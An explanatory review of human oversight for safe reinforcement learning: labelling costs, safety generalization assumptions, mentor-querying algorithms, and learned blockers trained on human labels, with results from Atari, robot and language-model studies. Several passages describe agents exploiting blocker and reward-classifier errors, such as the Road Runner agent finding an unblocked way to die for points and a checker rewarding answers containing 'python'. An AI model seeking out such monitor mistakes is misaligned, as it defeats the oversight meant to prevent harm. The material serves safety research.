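These agents usually choose one action every four frames, so an overseer could judge a quarter as many decisions as there are frames. The last column below uses 0.8 seconds per decision.

| Method | Result | Frames | Continuous oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Go-Explore* | First level completed (average) | 57.6 million | 133 days |
| *Go-Explore* | Third level completed (average) | 173 million | 400 days |
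| Mhammedi and Cohan | Average score of 48,444 | 100 million | 231 days |
| Mhammedi and Cohan | Average score of 98,249 | 400 million | 926 days |
| Lintunen and Machado | Full training run | 200 million | 463 days |
| Kapturowski and colleagues | Above the human baseline on all 57 games | 390 million | 903 days |

So the 2017 figure of 100 million frames is still about right, although scores are now far higher. The two fastest methods in the table depend on returning the game to a saved position. Mhammedi and Cohan treat each lost life as a failed attempt and continue from a surviving copy. That works in a simulator, but a robot that has fallen down the stairs can't return to a saved position at the top, and the overseer's purpose is to prevent the first fall.

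### How one experiment stayed within five hours

Xu and colleagues used the same formula to plan their labelling and needed much less time. Human oversight took about 3 hours for two simple tasks (steering a puck and moving a two-jointed arm) and about 5 hours for the four-legged robot. At about 0.1 seconds per label, that comes to roughly 108,000 and 180,000 labels, many more than in Pong.

Saunders and colleagues regard 0.1 seconds per label as the lower limit for a human. Nobody can consider ten separate questions a second, so this speed is plausible only if the person watches a continuous stream and reacts to the exceptions. The question in Xu and colleagues' work was also very easy, because they labelled only the obstacle itself as unsafe. The algorithm looked ahead by predicting the next few steps with a learned model of the environment.

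The researchers also kept ρ low in two other ways. They hid the collision penalty from the agent during the labelling phase, so it didn't learn to avoid the obstacle and kept producing unsafe examples. They also started some runs close to the obstacle.

An agent that acts at random reaches a danger far more often if it starts nearby. Suppose it has three possible actions at each step, and only one sequence of ten actions leads to the danger. It will get there about once in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 attempts, but about once in 27 if it starts three steps away. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) uses the same idea to find rewards instead of dangers. Random play in that game earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, so the method starts each run from a chosen point in a recorded game.

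Both techniques have drawbacks outside a simulator. An agent that never learns to avoid the obstacle will keep heading for it, so each unsafe example is a collision unless the person or a safety mechanism steps in. Starting the agent beside the obstacle produces labels that cover the area around it very well but the rest of the environment less well. For real machines, Xu and colleagues suggest using existing logs that contain accidents, which would supply unsafe examples without causing new accidents.

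### Which factor each remedy reduces

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez think constant intervention takes too much human effort to be practical in complex environments. The formula helps compare the ways of reducing that effort. Saunders and colleagues list most of them at the end of their paper.

There is little to gain from reducing t, the time per label. Going from 0.8 seconds to the limit of 0.1 makes labelling eight times faster, but still leaves two weeks of work in the 110-day case. Faster labelling may also mean more mistakes, so asking an easier question, as Xu and colleagues did, is safer than hurrying people through a hard one.

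Lowering ρ could save far more human time. In Pong, ρ differs by a factor of 600 between the careful agent and the beginner. Designers can start the agent near the danger, have it explore aggressively early on, or train it in a simulation to seek out catastrophes. They can also let the person take breaks while the agent is far from any danger or in a part of the environment that the blocker already handles well. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the person could come back whenever the agent is about to enter a new room. But the algorithm that decides when to call the person must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. If an action can wait, the system can block anything unfamiliar and send it to the person to judge later, so nobody has to be on call.

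A classifier that learns from fewer examples reduces N. N might also fall if people explain exactly what made an action catastrophic. Each label then takes longer, but an explanation that triples t still saves time overall if it cuts N to less than a third. Designers can also spread the labeling time over several agents by reusing one blocker, although each new agent may get into situations that the labels don't cover.

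Agents that learn from less experience would help in *Montezuma's Revenge*, because they would reach all the rooms sooner, but they would make the problem worse in Pong, because they would learn to avoid the zone sooner and ρ would rise earlier. Saunders and colleagues see more promise in agents that learn a model of the environment, since such an agent might predict a catastrophe without having tried the action, much as chemists avoid substances that nobody has yet been exposed to. Learning a model can require little experience. In *PoE-World* (2025), an agent built a model of *Montezuma's Revenge* from a brief demonstration that scored no points, and it was the only one of the agents compared to earn a positive score. A positive score in that test meant collecting the key, which is still far from exploring the whole pyramid.

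## When labels on some states can be trusted on others

Labels on some state-action pairs aren't enough to show whether other pairs are safe, because that also depends on how the states are related. Suppose a person has labelled all but one of the simulated car's 11,520 state-action pairs. Two complete tables still fit every label, one in which the last pair is safe and one in which it is unsafe, so without a further assumption the 11,519 labels are no help in judging the last pair. With m unlabelled pairs, 2ᵐ tables fit the labels, and any given unlabelled pair is safe in exactly half of them.

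An agent can't safely find out whether an action is harmful by trying it if the harm is permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two environments. In the first, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a trap, a state with no reward that the agent can never leave. In the second, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can only guess, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

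Researchers therefore assume that states are related in some way. Most commonly, they assume that similar states are about equally safe, that safety follows a smooth numeric function, or that the rule separating safe from unsafe states belongs to a known, limited class.

### Similar states, similar safety

Suppose every state-action pair has a numeric safety score f(s, a), and the pair is safe if the score is at least 0. Lipschitz continuity, which LoBiSaRL also relies on, limits how fast the score can change:

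|f(s, a) − f(s′, a)| ≤ L × d(s, s′),

where d is the distance between the two states and L is a constant. If L is 2 points per metre and rolling forward scores 6 at some spot in the living room, it scores at least 0 anywhere within 3 metres.

A yes-or-no label of "safe" means only that the safety score is at least 0. The score might be exactly 0, so the label doesn't guarantee safety even one centimetre away. For the label to hold over some distance, either the person has to judge whether the action is safe by some margin, or the algorithm has to tolerate small errors near the labelled states.

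The constant L is also a problem because it must hold everywhere. Safety changes abruptly at the top of the stairs, so L has to be large. With a large L, even a high score in the middle of an empty room guarantees safety only in a small area around it.

A Gaussian process is a less rigid model. It is a probability distribution over functions, with a kernel that specifies how strongly the scores of any two states are correlated. Once the agent has measured the score in some states, the model gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every other state. Suppose scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before any measurement, and the agent measures a score of 2, without noise, in one state. For another state whose score has correlation ρ with the first, the estimate is 2ρ and the standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²).

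- With ρ = 0.9, the estimate is 1.8 and the standard deviation 0.44. Two standard deviations below the estimate is 0.93, so the second spot is probably safe.
- With ρ = 0.5, the estimate is 1.0 and the standard deviation 0.87. Two standard deviations below is −0.73, so the agent should stay away for now.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines this with the Lipschitz condition. Let l(s′) be the lower confidence bound on the score in state s′, and h the lowest acceptable score. The algorithm accepts a new state s if l(s′) − L × d(s′, s) ≥ h for some state s′ that it has already accepted. It can therefore accept a state before the agent goes there, and the accepted region grows outwards from the starting point. The guarantee depends on how well the designer chooses the kernel and the value of L.

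### Rules from a limited class

The third assumption works with yes-or-no labels. Suppose rolling towards the stairs is safe beyond some distance θ and unsafe at θ or closer, but nobody knows θ. If a person labels the action safe at 1.5 metres, it is safe at every greater distance. If they label it unsafe at 0.3 metres, it is unsafe at every smaller one. Its safety is then unknown only between 0.3 and 1.5 metres.

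Two labels determine so many others because threshold rules are inflexible. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the flexibility of a class of rules. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. A threshold can label a single point safe or unsafe. Given two points, at 1 and 2 metres, it can label both safe, both unsafe, or only the farther one safe, but it can't label only the nearer one safe. Thresholds therefore have VC dimension 1. Rules of the form "safe between two distances" have VC dimension 2, because they can't produce the pattern safe, unsafe, safe on three points. Straight-line boundaries on a floor plan have VC dimension 3.

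Twenty different distances can be labeled in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, but a threshold can produce only 21 of them. A table that can assign any label to any pair has a VC dimension equal to its number of entries, which is the hopeless case from the start of this section.

The true rule has to belong to the class, which is a core assumption for Bennett and colleagues. If an electrical cord lies 3 metres from the stairs, the threshold rule classifies driving over it as safe because rolling forward was safe at 1.5 metres. A richer class could represent the cord but would need more labels.

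Even with the right class, a finite VC dimension limits the number of errors only if new states come from roughly the same distribution as the labelled ones. An opponent who chose the states could always pick another distance inside the remaining gap. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes such an opponent can force on even the best learner. It is infinite for thresholds on a continuous line, although their VC dimension is 1.

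### Why numbers extrapolate further than labels

Bennett and colleagues use two graphs of the same problem to show what yes-or-no labels leave out. The first shows a cluster of states where an action is safe and a cluster where it is unsafe, with a single boundary known to separate them. The boundary could lie anywhere between the clusters, so whether the action is safe in any state there is uncertain. Bennett and colleagues call this the region of disagreement, and their algorithm, SABRE, explores it to collect labels.

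The second graph shows numeric safety scores that follow a straight line on average. A line fitted to them gives a rough estimate of where the score crosses zero, and at 95 percent confidence only a narrow strip around that point is uncertain. The strip is far smaller than the gap in the first graph, even though the scores, unlike the labels, contain noise.

With numeric scores, a robot can also locate danger using measurements from safe states alone. Suppose the score for rolling forward rises in a straight line with distance from the stairs, and the robot measures 2 at 3 metres and 3 at 4 metres. The score must then reach zero at 1 metre. Two "safe" labels at the same distances don't show where rolling forward becomes unsafe within the last 3 metres, so someone has to judge the action nearer the edge to narrow this down.

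This advantage depends on the score changing linearly with distance. If the score drops faster near the stairs and reaches zero at 2 metres, the extrapolation classifies a metre of unsafe floor as safe. Scores are also harder to get from people, who were less consistent with scores than with binary labels in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. Scores work better for a quantity that an instrument can measure, such as the distance to an obstacle, than for a person's sense of what is acceptable.

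### Asking a mentor for an action

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, examine how safe an agent can be if it may ask for help but should need less of it over time. At each step t, the agent sees an input x and either takes an action y or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. The payoff μ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, provided that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is therefore the product

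μ(x₁, y₁) × μ(x₂, y₂) × … × μ(x_T, y_T).

The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. This is a strict standard, since an agent that is 99.9999 percent safe at every step has only a 37 percent chance of getting through a million steps. Total regret has to approach zero as T grows, whereas ordinary online learning requires only that the average regret per step does. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

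A good mentor gives the robot a safe action straight away. With safety labels, if the robot has five possible actions and a person labels one unsafe, it may take four more questions to find a safe one. But the mentor's choice doesn't show whether the other four actions were dangerous, so it can't replace labels for training a cost function. The mentor also has to know what to do, while a labeller only needs to recognise danger. The results below therefore don't carry over directly to a system that collects safety labels.

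To connect the states, Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any two inputs

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖.

Using the mentor's answer from a similar situation x′ in the present situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe only slightly. If L is 0.01 per metre, copying an answer from 10 centimetres away adds at most 0.001 to the risk. The agent only has to stay close to situations in which it has already asked the mentor. It doesn't have to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe, which a yes-or-no label can't reveal.

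### Why similarity is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, an agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe if its number of questions grows more slowly than T. Their construction has two actions, and its inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into f equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe. The payoff of the other is 1 at both edges of the section and dips to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are perfectly safe at the edges, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An agent that asks a question in one section therefore learns nothing about which action is safe in any other.

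Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, and its guesses there are wrong about half the time. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong steps, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would avoid it with certainty.

The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With fewer sections, the agent could ask a question in every one. With a million sections, the dips would be so shallow that even an agent that always chose wrongly would have about a 78 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. The result holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

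The mentor's policy in this construction can be any combination of choices across the sections, so the class of possible policies has VC dimension f, which grows without limit as T grows. Restricting the class would prevent this, but that isn't enough without local generalization either. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even with a finite VC dimension. A restricted class limits the number of mistakes, and local generalization limits the harm from each one.

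### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

The algorithm by Plaut and colleagues uses both assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class with a finite Littlestone dimension, or with a finite VC dimension if the inputs are not too concentrated in any one place. The designer first replaces the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it and gives each policy the same weight. Then, at each step:

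1. With a small probability, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and looks at the action this policy proposes.
3. It measures the distance to the nearest stored input for which the mentor chose that same action.
4. If the distance is above a set limit, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it. If not, it takes the proposed action.

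Step 3 compares only inputs with the same action. If the mentor turned left at a nearby spot, that doesn't help show that the robot can safely roll forward.

If the inputs have n dimensions, the number of questions grows no faster than T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2), ignoring constand logarithmic factors. For a million steps, that gives 100,000 questions with n = 1 and about 720,000 with n = 10. At the 0.8 seconds per answer that Saunders and colleagues measured for labels in Pong, answering them would take 22 hours with n = 1 and 160 hours with n = 10. Demonstrating an action probably takes longer than approving one.

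These figures are upper bounds for one algorithm. Another algorithm, or the same one in an easier environment, may need to ask a person far fewer questions. But the figures also omit factors that can be large. One is the greatest distance between inputs, raised to the power n. If that distance is 2 rather than 1, this factor alone is 1,024 for n = 10, and the bound exceeds the total number of steps.

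The bound on regret also weakens as the dimension n grows. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, it shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 1)), where T is the number of steps. After a million steps, this factor is 0.01 for n = 1 but still 0.52 for n = 10, where it takes 10⁴² steps to reach 0.01.

### When one action changes everything that follows

This model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so an agent that has fallen downstairs still does well by this measure if it then acts as the mentor would at the bottom. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to MDPs in which some errors are permanent and nobody resets the agent. They start the mentor and the agent in the same state and compare the total reward each collects on its own path.

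Local generalization now applies to the transition probabilities. Copying the mentor's action from a state at distance d may change the probability of any set of next states by at most L × d. The proof splits the regret into two losses, one from reaching worse states than the mentor and one from choosing worse actions in those states. The sum of the two losses is at most T + 1 times the agent's total regret in a problem whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. That total regret shrinks as T grows, so the average loss of reward per step approaches zero.

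The extension also improves the bound on the number of questions to T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). The table shows both bounds for a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 534,000 | 316,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |

The newer algorithm can handle twice as many dimensions with the same bound, which helps little when the input is a camera image. Plaut and colleagues don't consider it ready for practical use, partly because the agent must measure distances between states perfectly. They give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a suitable measure of distance would have to place the two far apart. The designer doesn't have to specify this measure, but the agent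 must still recognise when a state is unfamiliar, which remains a major open problem. The researchers expect that existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions, since the agent would no longer have to learn everything by asking.

An agent without a mentor may still be able to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that can either follow an existing policy or abstain for a reward of 0. The policy works well on familiar inputs, but its reward may be arbitrarily negative elsewhere. Because the reward is Lipschitz, the possible loss grows with distance from the familiar inputs, so the agent experiments only within a limited region and stops wherever it finds harm. This limits the damage but does not rule it out. If every input is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can learn safely, and the agent should always abstain. The approach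 also requires a harmless way to abstain, which a vacuum has because it can stop, but a car heading for a wall at 100 km/h does not.

### Bayesian agents with a mentor

An agent can also do without a distance between states if it has a list of complete hypotheses about its environment. Kosoy gives the agent a finite number N of hypotheses, each combining a set of transition probabilities with a policy for a human advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have some minimum chance of choosing the best action. The agent discards hypotheses that become too improbable. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it delegates the choice to the advisor. The advisor's actions in the kitchen can therefore establish that an action is safe on the landing, if they eliminate every hypothesis under which the advisor would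 never take that action there.

The number of delegations grows with only the fourth root of the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ). For a horizon of a million steps, that is about 32, ignoring constants. But it also grows with the number of hypotheses, N, to the power 1.5, so 100 hypotheses multiply the figure by 1,000. The agent can eventually do better than its advisor, which the guarantees of Plaut and colleagues don't cover. However, the true environment must be one of the hypotheses, and the states and actions must be finite.

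Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of models, which can include every environment that a computer program could simulate. Their agent takes the most probable models until they cover a fraction β of its total belief, say 95 percent, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. It asks the mentor for help when even that worst case has a value of zero, or when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

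This turns the problem from the start of the section into a safeguard. Suppose the vacuum has never driven over a cord. One possible model matches the real house exactly until the vacuum does so, and then gives zero reward forever. All past observations fit this model as well as they fit the true one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering this model, so any plan to drive over a cord is worth nothing in the worst case, even if the designer never mentioned cords.

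Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever causing such an event before the mentor does is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the initial probability of the true environment and c is the weight of the disastrous model relative to it. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1 percent takes a β of 0.99999999999. An initial period in which the mentor chooses every action could raise w considerably. The probability of asking the mentor falls to zero over time, and the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, but the proof gives no rate for either. Computing the agent's beliefs is also intractable for any rich set of models.

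Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify the method and bound how often the agent underperforms. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible to receive a very negative reward, −B. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore expects that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a great deal. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from strategies it would not have tried. Over T steps, the number of steps at which the agent falls noticeably short of the best mentor grows only slightly faster than T to the power 2/3.

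The random takeovers become rarer but longer, so the mentor is needed for a long time. At the millionth step with γ = 0.99, Ebtekar and Cohen's schedule starts a takeover with a probability of 1 percent, and each takeover lasts about 230 steps, so the mentor is still in control about 70 percent of the time.

Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem covers any event that a short enough program can recognise. If B is large enough, the agent will not be the first to trigger such an event. Each additional bit of program length doubles the B required. The agent can't be computed exactly, and they leave open how well an approximation would work. The agent also treats good and bad novelty alike, so with a large B, a robot vacuum may stay out of a newly built room until a mentor has driven it in.

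## Training a classifier to imitate the human's labels

The guarantees in the previous section require either a reliable measure of distance between states or a complete list of hypotheses, and nobody has either for a robot that sees through a camera. In practice, people train a neural network on the labels instead, and it has to learn from them which differences between images matter for safety. No theorem guarantees that it learns the right ones, so the evidence on whether it does comes from experiments.

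### From overseer to blocker

Saunders and colleagues tested this approach on three Atari games. Their scheme has three phases:

1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watches a beginner agent play a slowed-down game, and replaces and penalises each catastrophic action. The system stores every state-action pair, with a label that records whether the person blocked it.
2. The game stops while a network, the blocker, learns to predict these labels. The researchers keep some of the data out of training to test the network on it.
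3. The blocker takes over from the person, and the game runs at full speed for 12 to 24 hours. The blocker checks every action for as long as the agent runs.

The blocker receives the screen image and the proposed action, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. If the number exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the action. Letting a catastrophe through is much worse than blocking a harmless move, so Saunders and colleagues chose the threshold to avoid false negatives. They advise starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many safe actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the game.

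A blocked agent still has to act. In the experiments, either the system substituted an action that the human had specified in advance, or the agent chose again from its remaining actions. Both methods are easy in a game with a few buttons, but harder for a robot whose motors accept any value within a range.

### Results in three games

The researchers picked an outcome in each Atari game for the agent to avoid, as a stand-in for a real catastrophe. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 of these catastrophes in every game.

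| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

The Road Runner result is a fifty-fold improvement, but the agent still died about 100 times per million frames. The ways to die in that game are more varied than the ways to enter a zone, and the training data didn't cover them all.

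The Pong blocker also stopped every attempt to enter the zone by agents it had not been trained on, including one that used a different learning algorithm and one that had previously been rewarded for entering. A network can apparently learn a danger this simple well enough to block it regardless of which agent it oversees.

All three catastrophes were avoidable at the last moment. Xu and colleagues compared the scheme with their own in two versions of a task where a puck has to reach a target without touching a barrier. The puck can stop in a single step in one version, but needs about 13 steps to stop from full speed in the other. The original scheme prevented collisions only in the first version, because in the second the blocker intervened too late for the puck to stop.

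Their own method uses a learned model to predict several steps ahead and runs the same kind of blocker on every predicted state. If the blocker flags one as dangerous, a planner takes over and searches for a safer action. This brought collisions close to zero in both versions, as long as the predictions extended far enough for the puck to stop.

### Why the blocker has to stay

Saunders and colleagues also tested a simpler approach, in which the agent received the same penalties for catastrophes but nobody blocked its actions after the initial human oversight. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward the agent could get in a game, so causing a catastrophe could never increase its overall reward. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes, but in all three games it kept causing them at a low rate that showed no sign of reaching zero.

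One possible explanation was chance, because the Pong agent chose its actions partly at random. To check this, the researchers took an agent that had mastered Pong and counted its attempts to enter the zone, with and without randomness, and with learning on or off. The table shows attempts per game.

| How the agent chooses | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
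| Always its most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help as long as the agent was still learning. The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. An agent that avoids the zone gets no new examples of the penalty, while the rest of its training keeps changing the same network. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 30 percent, and it had to repeat the mistake occasionally to relearn to avoid it.

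Switching learning off prevents forgetting but also stops the agent from improving. Xu and colleagues instead stored unsafe experiences separately from safe ones so that training would keep including both, and they credit this with a clear reduction in catastrophes. A blocker doesn't forget, because its training has ended, so it can block a dangerous action however much the agent has forgotten, provided it classifies that action as unsafe.

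### Rare dangers and the choice of threshold

To see how reliable a blocker has to be, suppose an agent attempts something dangerous once in every 100,000 steps, as the trained Pong agent did, and runs for 100 million steps. Suppose also that the blocker misjudges 1 percent of dangerous actions and 1 percent of safe ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dangerous actions | 990 | 10 |
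| 99,999,000 safe actions | 999,990 | 98,999,010 |

This blocker is 99 percent accurate, yet it allows 10 catastrophes and blocks about a million harmless actions. Only about one in a thousand of its blocks prevents a catastrophe. A classifier that approved every action would be 99.999 percent accurate and prevent no catastrophes, so overall accuracy is almost useless as a measure of safety when catastrophes are this rare.

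A lower threshold would catch more of the 10 missed dangers but block even more safe actions. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of blocking a safe action. A game agent loses a moment, but a robot vacuum that turns back from every dark rug will leave much of the floor dirty. A person could review the blocked actions in about 220 hours at 0.8 seconds each, a hundredth of the time needed to watch everything. This review would not catch the 10 dangers that the blocker let through.

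A low miss rate is also hard to establish, because there are few dangerous examples to test on. Suppose researchers set aside 30 of the 120 catastrophes from the Pong experiment for testing, and the blocker catches all 30. At 95 percent confidence, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, which would mean 95 missed dangers in the example above.

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, offer a way to set the threshold with a guarantee. A person watches a robot with a fixed policy and stops each run when it becomes unsafe. The states in which the person stopped the robot are the error states. If there are N of them and the acceptable miss rate is ε, the method works as follows:

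1. For each error state, measure the distance to the nearest other error state.
2. Sort these N distances from smallest to largest.
3. Take the distance at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and call it r.
4. While the robot runs, give a warning whenever its state is within r of any error state.

If a future run becomes unsafe, the chance that it does so without a warning is at most ε. The proof relies on the new error state coming from the same distribution as the old ones, so its distance is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The guarantee holds for any measure of distance, though a poor one produces more false alarms. To reduce these, the method also uses the robot's distance from known safe states.

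The warning system was tested on a simulated drone with obstacles that its controller didn't know about. The drone crashed in 52 percent of the original runs. With 25 error states and ε set to 0.2, the warning system prevented every collision in 50 test runs.

With N examples of unsafe behaviour, the method can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/(N + 1). For 120 examples, the limit is 0.8 percent, or about 8 misses in 1,000 dangerous runs. A guarantee of 0.1 percent takes 999 examples, which are hard for a person to collect from a careful robot because it rarely behaves unsafely. The guarantee also requires the policy to stay the same, but a reinforcement learning agent's policy changes as it learns.

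### When the agent finds the classifier's mistakes

The calculation with 10 missed dangers assumes that the blocker's errors are spread at random, but in Road Runner they weren't. An early version of the blocker kept deaths low for 16 million frames, and then the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

This happened because the game made an agent that died at the right moment repeat part of the first level, where it could score more points than on the second. The blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but the agent eventually found another way, in a part of the screen that looked unlike the blocker's training examples. The blocker allowed it, the agent's score rose, and ordinary reinforcement learning made the behaviour more frequent. The agent didn't need to intend to deceive anyone, because trial and error with a reward amounts to a search for classifier mistakes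 that increase its reward.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data. The retrained blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, but did not eliminate deaths. The improvement suggests that human labelling errors had caused much of the failure.

A test on held-out data can't reveal this kind of failure, because the held-out frames come from the same early play as the training frames. A formula that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) use in *CriticHack* helps to show how large the effect can be. Suppose training maximises reward but also penalises the agent, with strength β, for departing from its original policy. The best policy then gives each run a probability proportional to

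p₀ × e^(r/β),

where p₀ is the run's original probability and r is its reward. Now suppose one run in 10,000 contains a danger that the blocker misses, and that all other runs earn the same reward. If the dangerous run earns 5β more than the others, its share rises to 1.5 percent. If it earns 10β more, its share rises to 69 percent. The blocker's score on the held-out data is the same in both cases.

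Research on language models supports the distinction between random and exploitable errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic checkers that grade a model's answers during training. Random errors mostly slowed learning. In one experiment, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40 percent of questions still scored 72 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 percent without errors, although a different model collapsed at 30 percent. Errors the model could learn to trigger were far more harmful. When a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", the share of correct answers fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a sound checker.

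### Using the classifier as a reward

Exploitation is a greater risk when the classifier's output is itself the reward, because any error that overrates the agent's behaviour directly increases its reward. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, trained a robot arm this way, using labels for success rather than safety. A person supplies 80 pictures of the finished task, a classifier learns to recognise success, and the robot's reward rises with the predicted probability of success.

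The robot failed every trial of all three tasks when the classifier was trained once in advance. A policy can exploit such a classifier by reaching states that differ from the training pictures and that the classifier wrongly scores as successes. Preventing this in advance would require examples of failure from the whole range of possible states.

The researchers therefore had the robot ask for more labels as it learned. At fixed intervals, it showed the person the state with the highest predicted probability of success since the last question. The person answered yes or no, and the classifier trained on the answer. This worked better than asking about the states where the classifier was least certain, because the false successes that the robot seeks out are the ones with high scores. A second remedy, which needed no extra labels, treated every state the robot had visited as a failure during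 training. This lowers the score of any wrong state the robot keeps returning to. The table shows success rates over 10 trials.

| Task | Questions | Fixed classifier | Questions only | Visited states only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

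The person labelled at most 1 in 250 of the robot's steps, so a few well-chosen labels can repair a classifier that an agent would otherwise exploit. But the robot asked the person to label states it had already reached, which is unsafe when a mistake could be a fall downstairs rather than a misplaced book.

*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) uses labels to supplement the ordinary reward. A person watches recorded play and labels actions, and sometimes states, as good or bad, or says that they can't tell. A network with ten output branches for actions and ten for states learns to predict these labels, and each branch is trained on a different random selection of them. The agent gets a small bonus for taking the action the network predicts is best, and another for reaching a state the network predicts is good. If the branches disagree too much, the agent gets no bonus.

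The researchers chose two Atari games that standard algorithms played badly. They began with 500 labels for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing, and added more during training. The agent averaged 187 points in Bowling, 21 percent more than a human expert, while a standard algorithm scored 70.5. In Skiing, it matched the expert. Labels on actions alone did nearly as well in Bowling as labels on both actions and states, but labels on states alone were not enough. With only one branch, there was no way to detect disagreement, and the average score fell below the expert's.

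Early in training, the agent could also exploit the bonuses by staying in one place to collect them, so the researchers added a penalty for barely moving. The game's own score limits the damage from wrong labels, since an agent that follows bad advice loses points. In Skiing, the agent did better than a policy that only followed the network's predictions. Safety labels usually lack such a correction, because a task reward, such as one for cleaning carpet, doesn't fall when the classifier misjudges a danger.

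### A high score can hide the error that matters

Recent reward models can score many tasks from video, but agents trained on them can still exploit their errors. Luo and colleagues trained a robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using scores from a model called Robometer. They repeated the training using the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task.

| | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
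|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Change with Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Change with the simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Judged by the success rate alone, training with Robometer would have seemed to work. The rate of wrong-drawer failures also rose on a physical robot, from 8 to 24 percent after training with Robometer, compared with 10 percent after training with the simulator's record.

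Robometer had also looked accurate beforehand. When comparing a successful run with a failed one, it gave the successful run the higher score 85 percent of the time. But when the failed run involved the wrong drawer, it did so only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure was still high because wrong-drawer runs made up only about 17 percent of the failures. Most of the other failed runs achieved little and were easy to recognise, and Robometer was right in about 91 percent of comparisons involving those other failures (0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85).

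One proposed check, done before any training, compares the average score of a type of failure with that of the behaviour it could replace. If the failure scores higher, the check predicts that it will become more common. Most of the original policy's runs were low-scoring failures, so opening the wrong drawer beat the average even though it scored no higher than success. The check predicted the outcome correctly in all nine studies that used it. It would also work for a blocker, but only for types of failure that somebody has already thought of.

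### When conditions change

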